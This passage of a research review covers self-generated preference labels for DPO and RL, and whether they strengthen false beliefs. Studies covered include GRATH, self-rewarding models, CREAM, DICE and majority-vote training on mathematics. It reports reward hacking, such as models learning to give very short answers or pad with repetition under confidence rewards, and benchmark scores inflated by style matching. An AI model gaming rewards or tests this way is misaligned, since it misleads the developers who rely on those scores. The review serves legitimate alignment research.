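ARC's official answers worked much less well than the model's own. DPO on the official pairs raised Llama 2 Chat only to 36.72% on MC1 and lowered Zephyr's score by 4.2 points. This suggests that the truth of the labels did not drive the gain from the model's own answers, since the official answers should then have worked at least as well.

*GRATH*'s second round of training could account for part of this difference. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared different kinds of answer using 700 pairs and one round of DPO for each. The self-written answers still did best. Adding the official answers to the prompt for the model to draw on made the result worse, as did replacing the six worked examples with examples from another dataset.

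They attribute this to the difference between the training data and the test. The six worked examples came from TruthfulQA's own sample questions, so the model's answers probably resembled the test's answers in form. In another experiment that supports this explanation, they trained on real TruthfulQA answers rewritten in Shakespearean English. Scores on ordinary test questions fell as the rewriting got heavier. A method can therefore gain many points on this test by matching its style, and the experiments do not separate that effect from any gain in truthfulness.

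*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) gave more reason for doubt. It found that a simple decision tree could in principle reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions, by using patterns in the answer options. The test's creators then released a version with two options per question to remove those patterns. MC1 also measures only how a model ranks answers that someone else has written, so a model could improve its score and still write the same falsehoods when it answers freely.

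The MC1 truthfulness score usually peaked after three or four rounds of DPO and then fell, as did scores on tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. When Chen and colleagues kept the original model as the reference throughout, the MC1 score rose steadily over ten rounds and the other scores held up, but the best MC1 score was lower. This fits the earlier mathematics, in which a fixed reference limits how far repeated training can move a model.

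### Answers written with and without a document

A document can supply a fact that the model has wrong. In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024) built their pairs on the assumption that an open-book answer is more truthful than a closed-book one. They had GPT-3.5 write 5,780 questions from Wikipedia passages, so each question should have an answer in its passage. They first used SFT to teach three models the format, training them partly on the models' own answers and partly on answers GPT-3.5 wrote with the passage in view.

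Each model then answered every question with the passage (open-book) and without it (closed-book). The chosen answer was the open-book answer generated by taking the most likely token at each step. For the rejected answer, Yeo and colleagues sampled ten closed-book answers and took the one that most contradicted the chosen answer, according to a separate classifier. For example, when asked for the lead single from Fiona Apple's album *Fetch the Bolt Cutters*, a model answered "Criminal", a song from a different album, without the passage and correctly answered "Shameika" with it.

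They then removed two kinds of pair. If other open-book samples often contradicted the chosen answer, they treated it as unreliable. If the closed-book samples mostly agreed with it, they assumed that the model could already recall the fact. Training on such a pair could do harm, because DPO would lower the probability of the rejected answer even if it was as good as the chosen one. The filters left 2,234 pairs for the largest model. Neither filter checks whether an answer is true, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time it is shown the passage would pass the first one.

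Yeo and colleagues tested the results on 200 new questions. GPT-4 read the source passage and judged which was more truthful, the model's answer from before DPO or its answer from after. They also repeated the training without any passages. In that version, the chosen answer was the closed-book sample that agreed best with the other samples, and the rejected answer was the one that agreed least.

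| Model size (parameters) | With passages: wins / losses (%) | Without passages: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 54 / 16 | 35.2 / 22.8 |
| 7 billion | 40.4 / 9.9 | 25.4 / 22.8 |
| 13 billion | 36.9 / 12 | 27.5 / 28.5 |

The 13-billion-parameter model's clear gain disappeared when the passages were removed. It lost on 28.5% of questions and won on 27.5%, a difference of about two questions out of 200, which isn't evidence that the training made it worse. The 7-billion-parameter model's small lead could also be due to chance. Only the smallest model clearly benefited from training on its own most consistent answers.

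Yeo and colleagues suggest that larger models vary less from one sample to the next, which leaves DPO less difference to learn from. It's also possible that more of the errors left in larger models are stable false beliefs, which agreement between samples cannot reveal. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. Removing the passages also required a new rule for picking both answers, so the experiment changed two things at once, though the passages clearly accounted for most of the effect.

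TruthfulQA scores can fail to reflect such gains. After training with passages, the 7-billion-parameter model won four times as often as it lost on the Wikipedia questions, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 41.4% to 40.2%.

Yeo and colleagues inferred from the trained models' performance that their assumption was sound. A direct check of the labels is less encouraging. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), Rosset, Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT answer Stack Exchange questions with and without web search results. Across 556 pairs, people preferred the answer written with search results only 57.4% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 71.2% of the time, so a developer who relied on GPT-4 to audit the labels would have thought the assumption much safer than the human preferences suggest.

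Rosset and colleagues found that ChatGPT could often answer well without the search results. Their stated rule was to discard any type of pair whose intended winner people preferred less than 70% of the time, and this type fell below that threshold. If every disagreement were a random labelling error, 42.6% of the labels would be wrong. By the formula for random flips, it would then take about 46 times as many pairs to match the bound for clean labels.

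But the annotators also considered usefulness, relevance and thoroughness, so the losing open-book answers were not necessarily false. Another part of the audit shows that preference is only loosely connected to truth. Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT corrupt the claims in its open-book answers while keeping them believable, and people preferred the original only 74.5% of the time.

The relevance of the retrieved text also matters. In 200 further pairs, both answers drew on retrieved passages, but only one answer's passages were relevant. People preferred that answer 89% of the time. The open-book assumption is therefore safest in a design like that of Yeo and colleagues, where the passage contains the answer and the filter keeps questions that the model gets wrong without the passage. The assumption is much weaker for general questions paired with whatever a search engine returns.

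### Reference texts and model confidence

Researchers can also use a document to check a model's answers after it has written them. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared labels from a reference text with labels from a model's confidence, keeping the rest of the training the same. They sampled several short biographies of each of 296 people and several answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims. Each claim was scored, and the answer with the higher average score in each pair was used as the chosen one.

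In the reference version, a small fact-checking model checked whether the relevant Wikipedia article supported each claim. In the confidence version, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" would become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1, an early Meta model, answered the question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group. This version needed GPT-3.5 to process the text but used no outside source of facts. It is similar to majority voting, but the vote is on each claim instead of each whole answer.

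| Model and training | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Medical answers: correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT only | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.75 / 6.31 |
| Llama 1, reference labels | 14.81 / 3.75 | 10.88 / 4.50 |
| Llama 1, confidence labels | 10.59 / 2.94 | 12.31 / 6.88 |
| Llama 2, SFT only | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.75 / 6.75 |
| Llama 2, reference labels | 17.06 / 2.00 | 12.53 / 3.47 |
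| Llama 2, confidence labels | 11.31 / 2.06 | 11.41 / 4.80 |

Reference labels cut the number of false claims in every case without reducing the number of correct ones. Confidence labels cut false claims in biographies by almost as much, but they also reduced the number of correct claims. On medical questions, Llama 1 made more false claims after training on confidence labels, rising from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer. It also made more correct claims, so the share of claims that were correct rose slightly, from 63.0% to 64.2%.

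One would expect this difference between the two subjects if confidence exposes invented facts better than it exposes misconceptions. Invented birth years will probably vary between samples, while medical mistakes may more often be errors the model has learned and repeats. However, Tian and colleagues didn't sort the errors by type, and the rise on medical questions may not be robust. When they compared several ways of computing confidence, the resulting models made between 4.78 and 6.16 errors per medical answer.

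Llama 1 supplied the confidence scores for both models, so the Llama 2 results do not show what happens when a model learns from its own confidence. The same tool produced the reference labels and counted the errors, which could favour the version trained on those labels. As a check, Tian and colleagues paid people to count errors in Llama 1's answers, but only for the reference version and not for the one trained on confidence scores. By this count, the share of correct claims after reference training rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers.

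### Removing a cue or adding a hint

Consistency training makes a narrower assumption. Language models often change their answers when a prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Developers can ask the same question without the remark, record the model's answer without checking whether it is right, and use SFT to teach the model to give that answer when the remark is present.

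Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86% on new tasks, and from other kinds of cues by 37% on average. Irpan and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that the method also made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief.

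The assumption behind this training is reasonable for its purpose, because a misleading cue pushes the model away from what it would otherwise say, and removing the cue should give a better answer on average. But the training can restore only the accuracy the model has without the cue. If the model is wrong on the plain question, its wrong answer becomes the target. A user's remark can also be right, so a model that has learned to ignore all such remarks may repeat its own mistake after someone corrects it.

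*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, by adding a hint to the prompt. One model, the Proposer, wrote a difficult request and a short hint. A second model, the Generator, answered the request with and without the hint. The hinted answer was treated as the chosen one and the unhinted answer as the rejected one. No judge compared the two answers, and nobody checked whether either was true.

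To find useful hints, they measured how much a hint changed the Generator's view of its own unhinted answer:

δ = average over the pieces of the unhinted answer of [ log p(piece, without the hint) − log p(piece, with the hint) ]

If the hint lowers the probability of a piece of text from 0.50 to 0.40, that piece contributes 0.22 to the average. They rewarded the Proposer for a large δ and penalized long hints and repetitive questions. For DPO, they kept only the half of the pairs with the lower δ, because a very large δ might make training unstable or mean that the hint had given the answer away. The retained pairs had an average δ of about 0.05, so a typical hint made each piece of the original answer about 5% less probable.

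This number measures how far a hint moves the model, whether towards the truth or away from it. A confident false hint can make a correct answer less probable, as a good hint can with a wrong answer. The paper's theoretical guarantee allows for this with an error term for wrongly labelled pairs, but the guarantee is useful only if that term is small. That requires the hinted answer to be better in nearly all the retained pairs, and the experiments did not measure how often it was.

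The gains after two rounds were modest. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 33.95% to 35.43% on average across tests of chat, instruction-following and mathematics. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 7.19% to 12.40%, or about one and a half more problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 42.77% to 43.90% on average, mostly through better chat scores. None of these tests measured factual accuracy. Over 70% of the training pairs for Qwen concerned advice, writing and other tasks without a single right answer. A hint can plausibly improve the structure of such answers without adding any facts, so the results are little evidence of whether the method would repeat or strengthen a false belief.

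### One misconception in each method

These methods treat the same false belief differently. Suppose, as before, that when asked for Australia's capital, the model outputs Sydney 62.5% of the time and Canberra 37.5% of the time.

| Basis of the label | Likely training data | Effect on the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asked for a correct and an incorrect answer | Sydney chosen, sometimes with Canberra rejected | Usually strengthens it |
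| Open-book answer over closed-book answer | Canberra chosen, Sydney rejected, if the passage names the capital | Corrects it |
| Most consistent answer over least consistent | Sydney chosen, Canberra rejected | Strengthens it |
| Claims checked against a reference text | Canberra chosen, Sydney rejected | Corrects it |
| Claims scored by the model's confidence | Either one chosen, more or less by chance | Little effect from this claim alone |
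| Answer to the question without a cue | Sydney as the target 62.5% of the time | Keeps it, and may make it harder to correct |
| Hinted answer over unhinted answer | Depends on the hint | Could go either way |

The method of Tian and colleagues bases a claim's confidence score on the size of the largest group of matching answers, whether or not the claim belongs to that group. A claim that the capital is Sydney and a claim that it is Canberra both lead to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The model names Sydney in about 12 or 13 of its 20 answers, so both claims score roughly 0.63.

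In a longer answer, this rule can still favour falsehoods. Suppose one paragraph repeats a myth that the model would repeat 19 times out of 20, and another states an obscure truth that the model gets right only half the time. The myth scores 0.95 and the truth about 0.5, so the paragraph with the myth becomes the chosen answer if the other claims score equally. This is a systematic label error, because every paragraph that touches on the myth's subject gets the same advantage.

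The hinted pair depends on which facts the Proposer has learned. A hint such as "a country's capital is often not its largest city" would probably move the Generator towards Canberra, while "Think of the city with the famous opera house" would move it towards Sydney. If both models start from the same base model, as they may in *G-Zero*, they will probably make the same error, which makes the second kind of hint more likely.

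### Whether only the difference has to be right

Supporters of constructed labels can accept that many chosen answers are false, because each one only has to be better than the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues concluded this from the wrong answers in their own data. They also found that SFT on the chosen answers alone mostly made their models less truthful, while DPO on the pairs mostly made them more truthful.

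Geng and colleagues provided broader evidence in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, marked as chosen, with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, marked as rejected. On a standard set of 11 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model built from the same base with help from much stronger models. The trained model was larger than both models that wrote the answers, so it was not simply imitating a better one.

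Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They argue that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how good the trained model can become. Their theory starts from the model that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws:

new probability ∝ reference probability × ( share among chosen answers / share among rejected answers )^(1/β)

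The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to one. In the Australian example, suppose the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the model, 62.5% Sydney, and the chosen answers are slightly better but still 55% Sydney. With β at 1, the trained model exactly matches the chosen answers and answers Canberra 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the model answers Canberra 93% of the time. It is then far more accurate than the answers it was trained on, in line with the defence.

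The same exponent also amplifies small errors. If the chosen answers are 65% Sydney instead of 55%, they are only slightly worse than the model's ordinary answers, but with β at 0.1 the trained model answers Sydney 83% of the time, up from 62.5%. The difference between the chosen and rejected answers can therefore matter more than the quality of the chosen answers. Whether training helps on a particular fact depends only on whether the chosen answers get that fact right more often than the rejected ones.

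This advantage disappears if developers keep replacing the rejected answers with fresh ones from the model in training. Pan and colleagues show that, for small β, DPO then becomes almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers. In the example with 55% Sydney, the model would settle at about 44% Canberra, close to the chosen answers and far below 93%. As the theory predicts, the two methods scored similarly in their experiments. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares chat answers with those of a strong model, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT scored 35.8. On TruthfulQA, the scores were 58.0 and 57.1. Methods that refresh the rejected answers every round, as *G-Zero* does, come closer to this kind of DPO, so they protect less against false chosen answers.

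Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of answer quality directly, using an 8-billion-parameter model. They collected five answers to each prompt from various sources and ranked them with a reward model. On UltraFeedback, a large dataset, they first trained the model on pairs of the two lowest-ranked answers. Even these pairs raised its AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8 and its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1. Replacing the chosen answers with the best ones, while keeping the same rejected answers, raised the scores further, to 36.5 and 62.2.

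Another experiment separated the quality of the chosen answer from the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, while a wider gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, training on pairs from the two lowest ranks reduced the score on an instruction-following test from 74.3 to 66.5.

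These results are compatible with those of Geng and colleagues. A valid difference between two weak answers is often enough for some improvement, and raising the quality of the chosen answer usually brings more. But neither set of experiments tests the defence in cases where a shared misconception would defeat it. Pan and colleagues measured quality with a reward model's score, which doesn't measure truth, and many of the answers came from models other than the one in training. Geng and colleagues relied on a larger model being better than a smaller one on average, which doesn't show whose answer is truer on a fact that both have learned wrongly.

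The defence also doesn't explain *GRATH*'s result very well. The official ARC pairs always ranked a right answer above a wrong one, so their differences were all valid. Training on them raised Llama 2 Chat's score by 6.5 points, while two rounds on the unchecked, self-written pairs raised it by 24.5. The self-written pairs also produced a larger gain when both sets had one round and the same number of pairs. The extra gain therefore did not come from a more reliable ordering of true and false answers.

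## Experiments in which a model scores its own answers

A constructed label does not depend on what the two answers contain. Researchers can instead have a model score its own answers, using a written judgement, the probabilities it assigns to them, or a vote among its samples. Training on these scores usually helps at first, but in long runs on mathematics problems the gains later disappeared. According to the best evidence, the main cause was wrong labels, which became more common as training went on.

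### Written judgements

For their self-rewarding method, Yuan and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train the pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a fine-tuned version of the model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the scores that agreed with the human ranking. Human preferences thus shaped how the model judged answers before it began training on its own scores, although nobody labelled the preference pairs built from those scores.

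A fixed model, Llama 2 Chat, wrote new prompts, and the model in training answered them and scored its answers. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs of these answers. The updated model then answered and scored more prompts, which gave 6,942 pairs for a second round. The three "iterations" in the paper are one round of SFT and two of DPO. The researchers decided when to stop training by having an outside model, Claude 2, compare successive saved versions.

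GPT-4 judged most of the results by comparing answers to 256 test prompts. It saw each pair in both orders, and Yuan and colleagues counted a tie if its two verdicts disagreed. The model from the first DPO round beat its predecessor on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. The second round's model beat the first's on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and found that each later model had a larger advantage over a baseline trained only on human answers.

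The results differed by task. In the table, GPT-4 judged the first three rows, and the others come from tests with known answers.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO round 1 | After DPO round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Writing, humanities, science and similar (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
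| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science (%) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions, short factual questions (%) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge (%) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the results on tests with known answers as roughly level, and suggest that the training prompts had little to do with those skills. But Natural Questions is the test closest to factual recall, and the model's score on it fell by 3.6 points, or about a tenth of the questions it had been getting right. GPT-4 came to prefer the model's answers more often even as the model got slightly worse at short factual questions. The experiment doesn't show why the score fell. Longer, chattier answers may be poorly suited to such a test, and DPO on human-labelled pairs might have had a similar effect.

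In the test against GPT-4 Turbo, the model's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as they had been after supervised fine-tuning, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may explain part of the higher ratings. When they sorted the same prompts by subject, they found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. They concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had.

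The model's judging also improved slightly. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% after SFT to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the loop added no new examples of judging. The judging examples in the SFT stage had a much larger effect, as a model trained without them agreed with the human rankings only 65.1% of the time. With a differently worded scoring prompt, that model's agreement was 26.6%. These figures measure agreement with human preferences, so they don't show whether the judge got better at noticing false claims. Self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own answers above others of equal quality, can have little effect in this loop because the model only compares its own answers with one another.

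### Smaller models

The method worked much less well on models about a tenth of the size. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested it on versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. When Llama 3 scored its answers through written judgements, its average score on five tests started to fall in the first round. The main experiments therefore used the implicit reward, which is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under an earlier version, the same kind of ratio as in the DPO loss. An answer that training has made twice as probable scores 0.69, and one it has made half as probable scores −0.69. The score shows which answers earlier training has favoured, and computing it requires no written judgement from the model.

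Wang, He and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train each model on about 3,400 human-written examples, then ran two rounds of DPO on pairs of its own answers that it had scored. The 21,000 prompts included training questions from the five tests, without their answers. For comparison, an outside reward model did the scoring, with help from the known answers. After SFT, the average score was 80.2% for Llama 3 and 49.4% for Llama 2.

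| Source of the scores | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 81.0 | 80.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| The model itself, with CREAM | 81.7 | 83.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Outside reward model and known answers | 83.1 | 82.1 | 58.9 | 59.3 |

Self-scoring improved Llama 3 slightly, but the gain began to shrink in the second round. It made Llama 2 worse, and the second round did much more harm than the first. The same kind of training with outside scores raised Llama 2 by about ten points, so its poor result with self-scoring came largely from the quality of the labels.

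CREAM, the remedy that Wang, He and colleagues proposed, uses disagreement between successive versions of a model as a warning. The current model and the previous one both rank the answers to each prompt. The method then calculates C, the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, and trains on

loss = C · loss(label as given) + (1 − C) · loss(label reversed)

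Without this correction, successive versions of Llama 3 ranked only 39% of pairs in the same order after the first round and 46% after the second, less than the 50% expected by chance. With the correction, the figures were 73% and 92%. Under the earlier formula for flipped labels, the reward gap at C = 0.73 settles at about 1.0 instead of growing without limit.

One of the paper's examples shows an error that this comparison can catch. The model trained without CREAM was asked for the date six weeks after March 5, and it wrote a muddled calculation ending in April 5 instead of April 16. The version that wrote this answer ranked it first, and the next version ranked it third.

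The same comparison would not catch a false belief that persists from one model to the next. If two successive models both favour Sydney as Australia's capital, their agreement raises C. C is also a single number for the whole dataset, so the correction weakens training on every pair equally, whether or not the label is doubtful. It seems to work by reducing overconfidence by a well-chosen amount, which helps when many labels are unstable. Even with CREAM, the scores ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. Using an outside reward model for the comparison instead of the previous model raised Llama 2's first-round average from 48.8% to 50.2% but made almost no difference to Llama 3.

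### Mixing in older preference data

Using the implicit reward repeatedly can turn a partial preference for an error into a consistent one. Suppose one round of training raises the probability of Sydney from 62.5% to 73.5%, as in the earlier example of constructed labels. Measured against the model from before that round, Sydney's implicit reward is then 0.16 and Canberra's is −0.35. In the next round, Sydney therefore wins every pair that contains both answers, whereas the earlier labels favoured this error 62.5% of the time. The effect is less clear-cut with long answers, but each round should still tend to favour whatever the previous round rewarded.

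Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tried to limit such drift by mixing in older data. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO on UltraFeedback. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a new pair. Each training set combines new pairs with some of the original ones, whose labels come from outside the model. The paper calls the original pairs human preference data, although GPT-4 supplied the labels.

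The researchers also corrected a bias towards length. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Subtracting a small penalty for each character reduced the difference to 21. This correction was possible because a program can count characters, but a developer would need to know the truth to measure and subtract a bias towards a false belief.

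After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 18.2% to 27.6% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One more round of DPO on the old pairs alone reached only 13.4% and 20.2%, respectively. The self-scored pairs therefore contributed much of the gain, and the old pairs supplemented them. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose β based on performance on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which probably inflates the result somewhat.

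These gains reflect a judge model's preferences, so they do not show that old data limit factual errors. In principle, old pairs can limit errors about the facts they cover. If 20% of the pairs about Australia's capital come from a reliable source and the rest favour Sydney, the reward gap still favours Sydney, but it settles at 1.4 instead of growing without limit. Old pairs on other subjects would not limit this error.

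### Votes and confidence as rewards

For mathematics problems, researchers can check a model's rewards against the correct answers throughout training. He and colleagues did this while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on about 17,000 problems, using a majority vote among eight answers as the reward. In a parallel run, they used the correct answers instead. They then tested both models on three sets of competition problems, generating 32 solutions per problem.

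At first, training on votes did as well as training on true answers, or better. Later in the voting run, the rewards matched the true answers less and less often and accuracy on the competition problems fell, but a developer without the true answers would have seen only that the reward kept rising.

He and colleagues varied the settings to see whether better engineering would prevent the collapse. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. It came sooner with larger votes, within 180 steps for 32 answers per vote and within 220 for 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass.

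A penalty for departing from the reference model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, but its weight β was just 0.005. At that value, the earlier formula allows the odds on the majority answer to grow by a factor of e^200, so the penalty could hardly restrain the model. The run therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a stronger penalty.

Rewards based on the model's confidence failed in stranger ways. One rewarded the probability of the whole answer, which favours brevity, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, so the model learned to pad its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. Performance declined more gradually with majority voting and with a reward for keeping each prediction far from an even spread over the vocabulary.

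Stability differed greatly between models. Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning stayed accurate throughout. Larger models were not more stable in these comparisons, since Qwen3-4B failed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under voting also gained more from training on true answers. He et al. therefore propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how well it will learn, a test that takes little compute. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards agree with the truth, so the test requires true answers, although they say it does not.

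Under that definition, a wrong answer outside the majority counts as agreement, because it earns nothing from the vote and would earn nothing if scored against the correct answer. Agreement can therefore fall below 1% only if nearly every sample matches a wrong majority answer. For that to happen, the model must have started getting questions wrong that it had been answering correctly. The convergence theorem rules this out by assuming a stable majority, but Ding's shared direction could explain it.

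### Few problems and many

In He and colleagues' 25 single-problem runs, described earlier, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three. In the two runs where it became right, the highest-scoring of the eight samples was usually correct during training, so the reward favoured the correct answer even though the model initially preferred a wrong one. In the run where it became wrong, the highest-scoring sample kept switching between correct and incorrect answers.

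The threshold between 128 and 512 problems comes from runs of 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. The 32-, 128- and 512-problem runs were repeated with three random seeds. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set (32 problems) and about once in the largest (16,384), so too much practice on individual problems can't be the explanation.

The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, whereas a large set forces its general behaviour to change. As evidence, they report that the model's probabilities moved about twice as far from their starting point with 512 problems as with 32. This is a correlation, so the greater movement could be either a cause or a result of the collapse.

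### Removing the wrong votes

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the role of wrong labels directly. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on true answers, on majority votes, or on majority votes with zero weight for every problem where the vote was wrong. When all the votes counted, performance rose and then fell sharply, and the votes had become less accurate before the fall. Performance stayed stable when the wrong votes had zero weight. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and on a set of logic puzzles.

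This is the strongest evidence that wrong labels drive the collapse, because the two voting runs used the same model, method and source of labels. However, the problems where the vote is wrong are also the hardest for the model, so masking them left a smaller and easier set. Removing the same number of problems at random would have separated these effects. But the remaining set was presumably still far larger than the 512 problems on which ordinary voting had failed for He and colleagues.

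Masking requires the true answer to every problem, so it is not a practical remedy. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore asked which true answers would be most worth obtaining. The training algorithm turns rewards into updates by subtracting the average reward of a problem's eight answers from each answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Their measure is the distance between the eight resulting numbers when the vote sets the rewards and the eight when the true answer sets them.

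If a model answers Sydney five times and Canberra three times, scoring by majority vote gives each Sydney answer +0.77 and each Canberra answer −1.29. Scoring by the true label, Canberra, reverses the signs, and the distance between the two lists of scores is 5.66, the largest possible. Correcting this vote turns a harmful update into an equally strong helpful one. If all eight answers were Sydney, however, each would earn the average reward under either label, so every score would be zero, as would the distance between the lists.

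The measure therefore gives the highest priority to mistakes on which the model's sampled answers are divided, and none to mistakes that appear in every sample. This is reasonable for this kind of training, which cannot reward a right answer that never appears among the samples, but it would leave the model's most consistent errors uncorrected.

Since the measure depends on the true answer, Wang, Lu and colleagues trained two small networks to estimate it in advance from the model's internal activations, the spread of its votes and the length of its answers. For the mathematics runs with Qwen3, the method kept the votes on the 10% or 25% of problems that looked most reliable, obtained true answers for another 20% and discarded the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

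| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with 20% true answers chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Reliable-looking votes, with 20% true answers chosen by the method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers only | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

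Supplying true answers for a random fifth of the problems brought almost no benefit, because most of the remaining wrong votes still harmed training. Training on that fifth alone, with no votes, worked better than training on all the problems. When the problems to label were chosen rather than picked at random, labelling a fifth of them recovered most of the difference between voting and full supervision. Wang, Lu and colleagues judged each method by its best saved version, so the figures for plain voting probably leave out its later collapse. The best version from plain voting was still well ahead of the starting model at every size.

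On logic puzzles, votes were a much worse substitute for true answers. The smallest model started at 0.8% and averaged 3.6% after training on votes, compared with 20.9% after training on true answers. It gave so few right answers at the start that voting could provide little useful training data.

### Wrong votes that still helped

Training on wrong labels doesn't always make a model worse at other problems. He and colleagues trained the model only on 32 problems for which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In the first steps, the most common answer happened to be right for one or two of the problems. After about 100 steps it was wrong for all of them, and the model was becoming steadily more consistent in its mistakes. Its accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved.

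An even narrower test gave a similar result. They trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong. In each case, two problems it had not trained on changed from wrong to right, but these same two had also changed when the model trained on them directly. The model's most confident samples for these two problems already tended to be correct, so almost any training that increased its confidence might have had this effect, and two favourable problems cannot show how often it happens.

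A plausible explanation for the gain on new problems is that the training improved how the model presents its answers. A pretrained model with little practice as an assistant may stop too early, drift off topic or fail to put its result where the marking program looks for it. Rewarding consistent answers can correct these habits even if the answers are wrong. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early gains partly to learning the output format. The gain therefore doesn't imply that training corrected the model's wrong answers, and on the training problems it reinforced them.

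Other results are harder to explain by format alone. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition and tested it on the same problems. Before training, the most common of 1,024 answers was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. If training had only taught each model to always give its initial majority answers, its accuracy could not have risen above that of the initial majority vote. More majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training than from right to wrong.

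The set is small, and a rise of 17 points amounts to about five problems. Both models specialise in mathematics, and He and colleagues mention concerns that some models may have been trained on benchmark problems, which would make correct answers easier to bring out. Still, the result is an exception to the rule that voting only reinforces what a model already prefers. It fits the finding that small sets are safe, and adapting a model to a few dozen problems looks like the most defensible use of voting.

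### Rewards checked by computation

For some tasks, a program can check answers that are hard to produce, for example by running code against tests, evaluating a proposed integral at several points or verifying each step of a formal proof. The model still writes its own training data, but the program's check replaces the model's own scoring in determining which answers are rewarded, so a wrong answer fails however often the model gives it.

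A study by He and colleagues explored this idea with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46, as 25 + 3 × 7. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 4,000 puzzles and compared three rewards: a program's verdict, the model's confidence, and the model's own verdict after it followed a written checklist. The last is a self-judged label for a task where checking is easy, although they discuss it as an example of outside verification.

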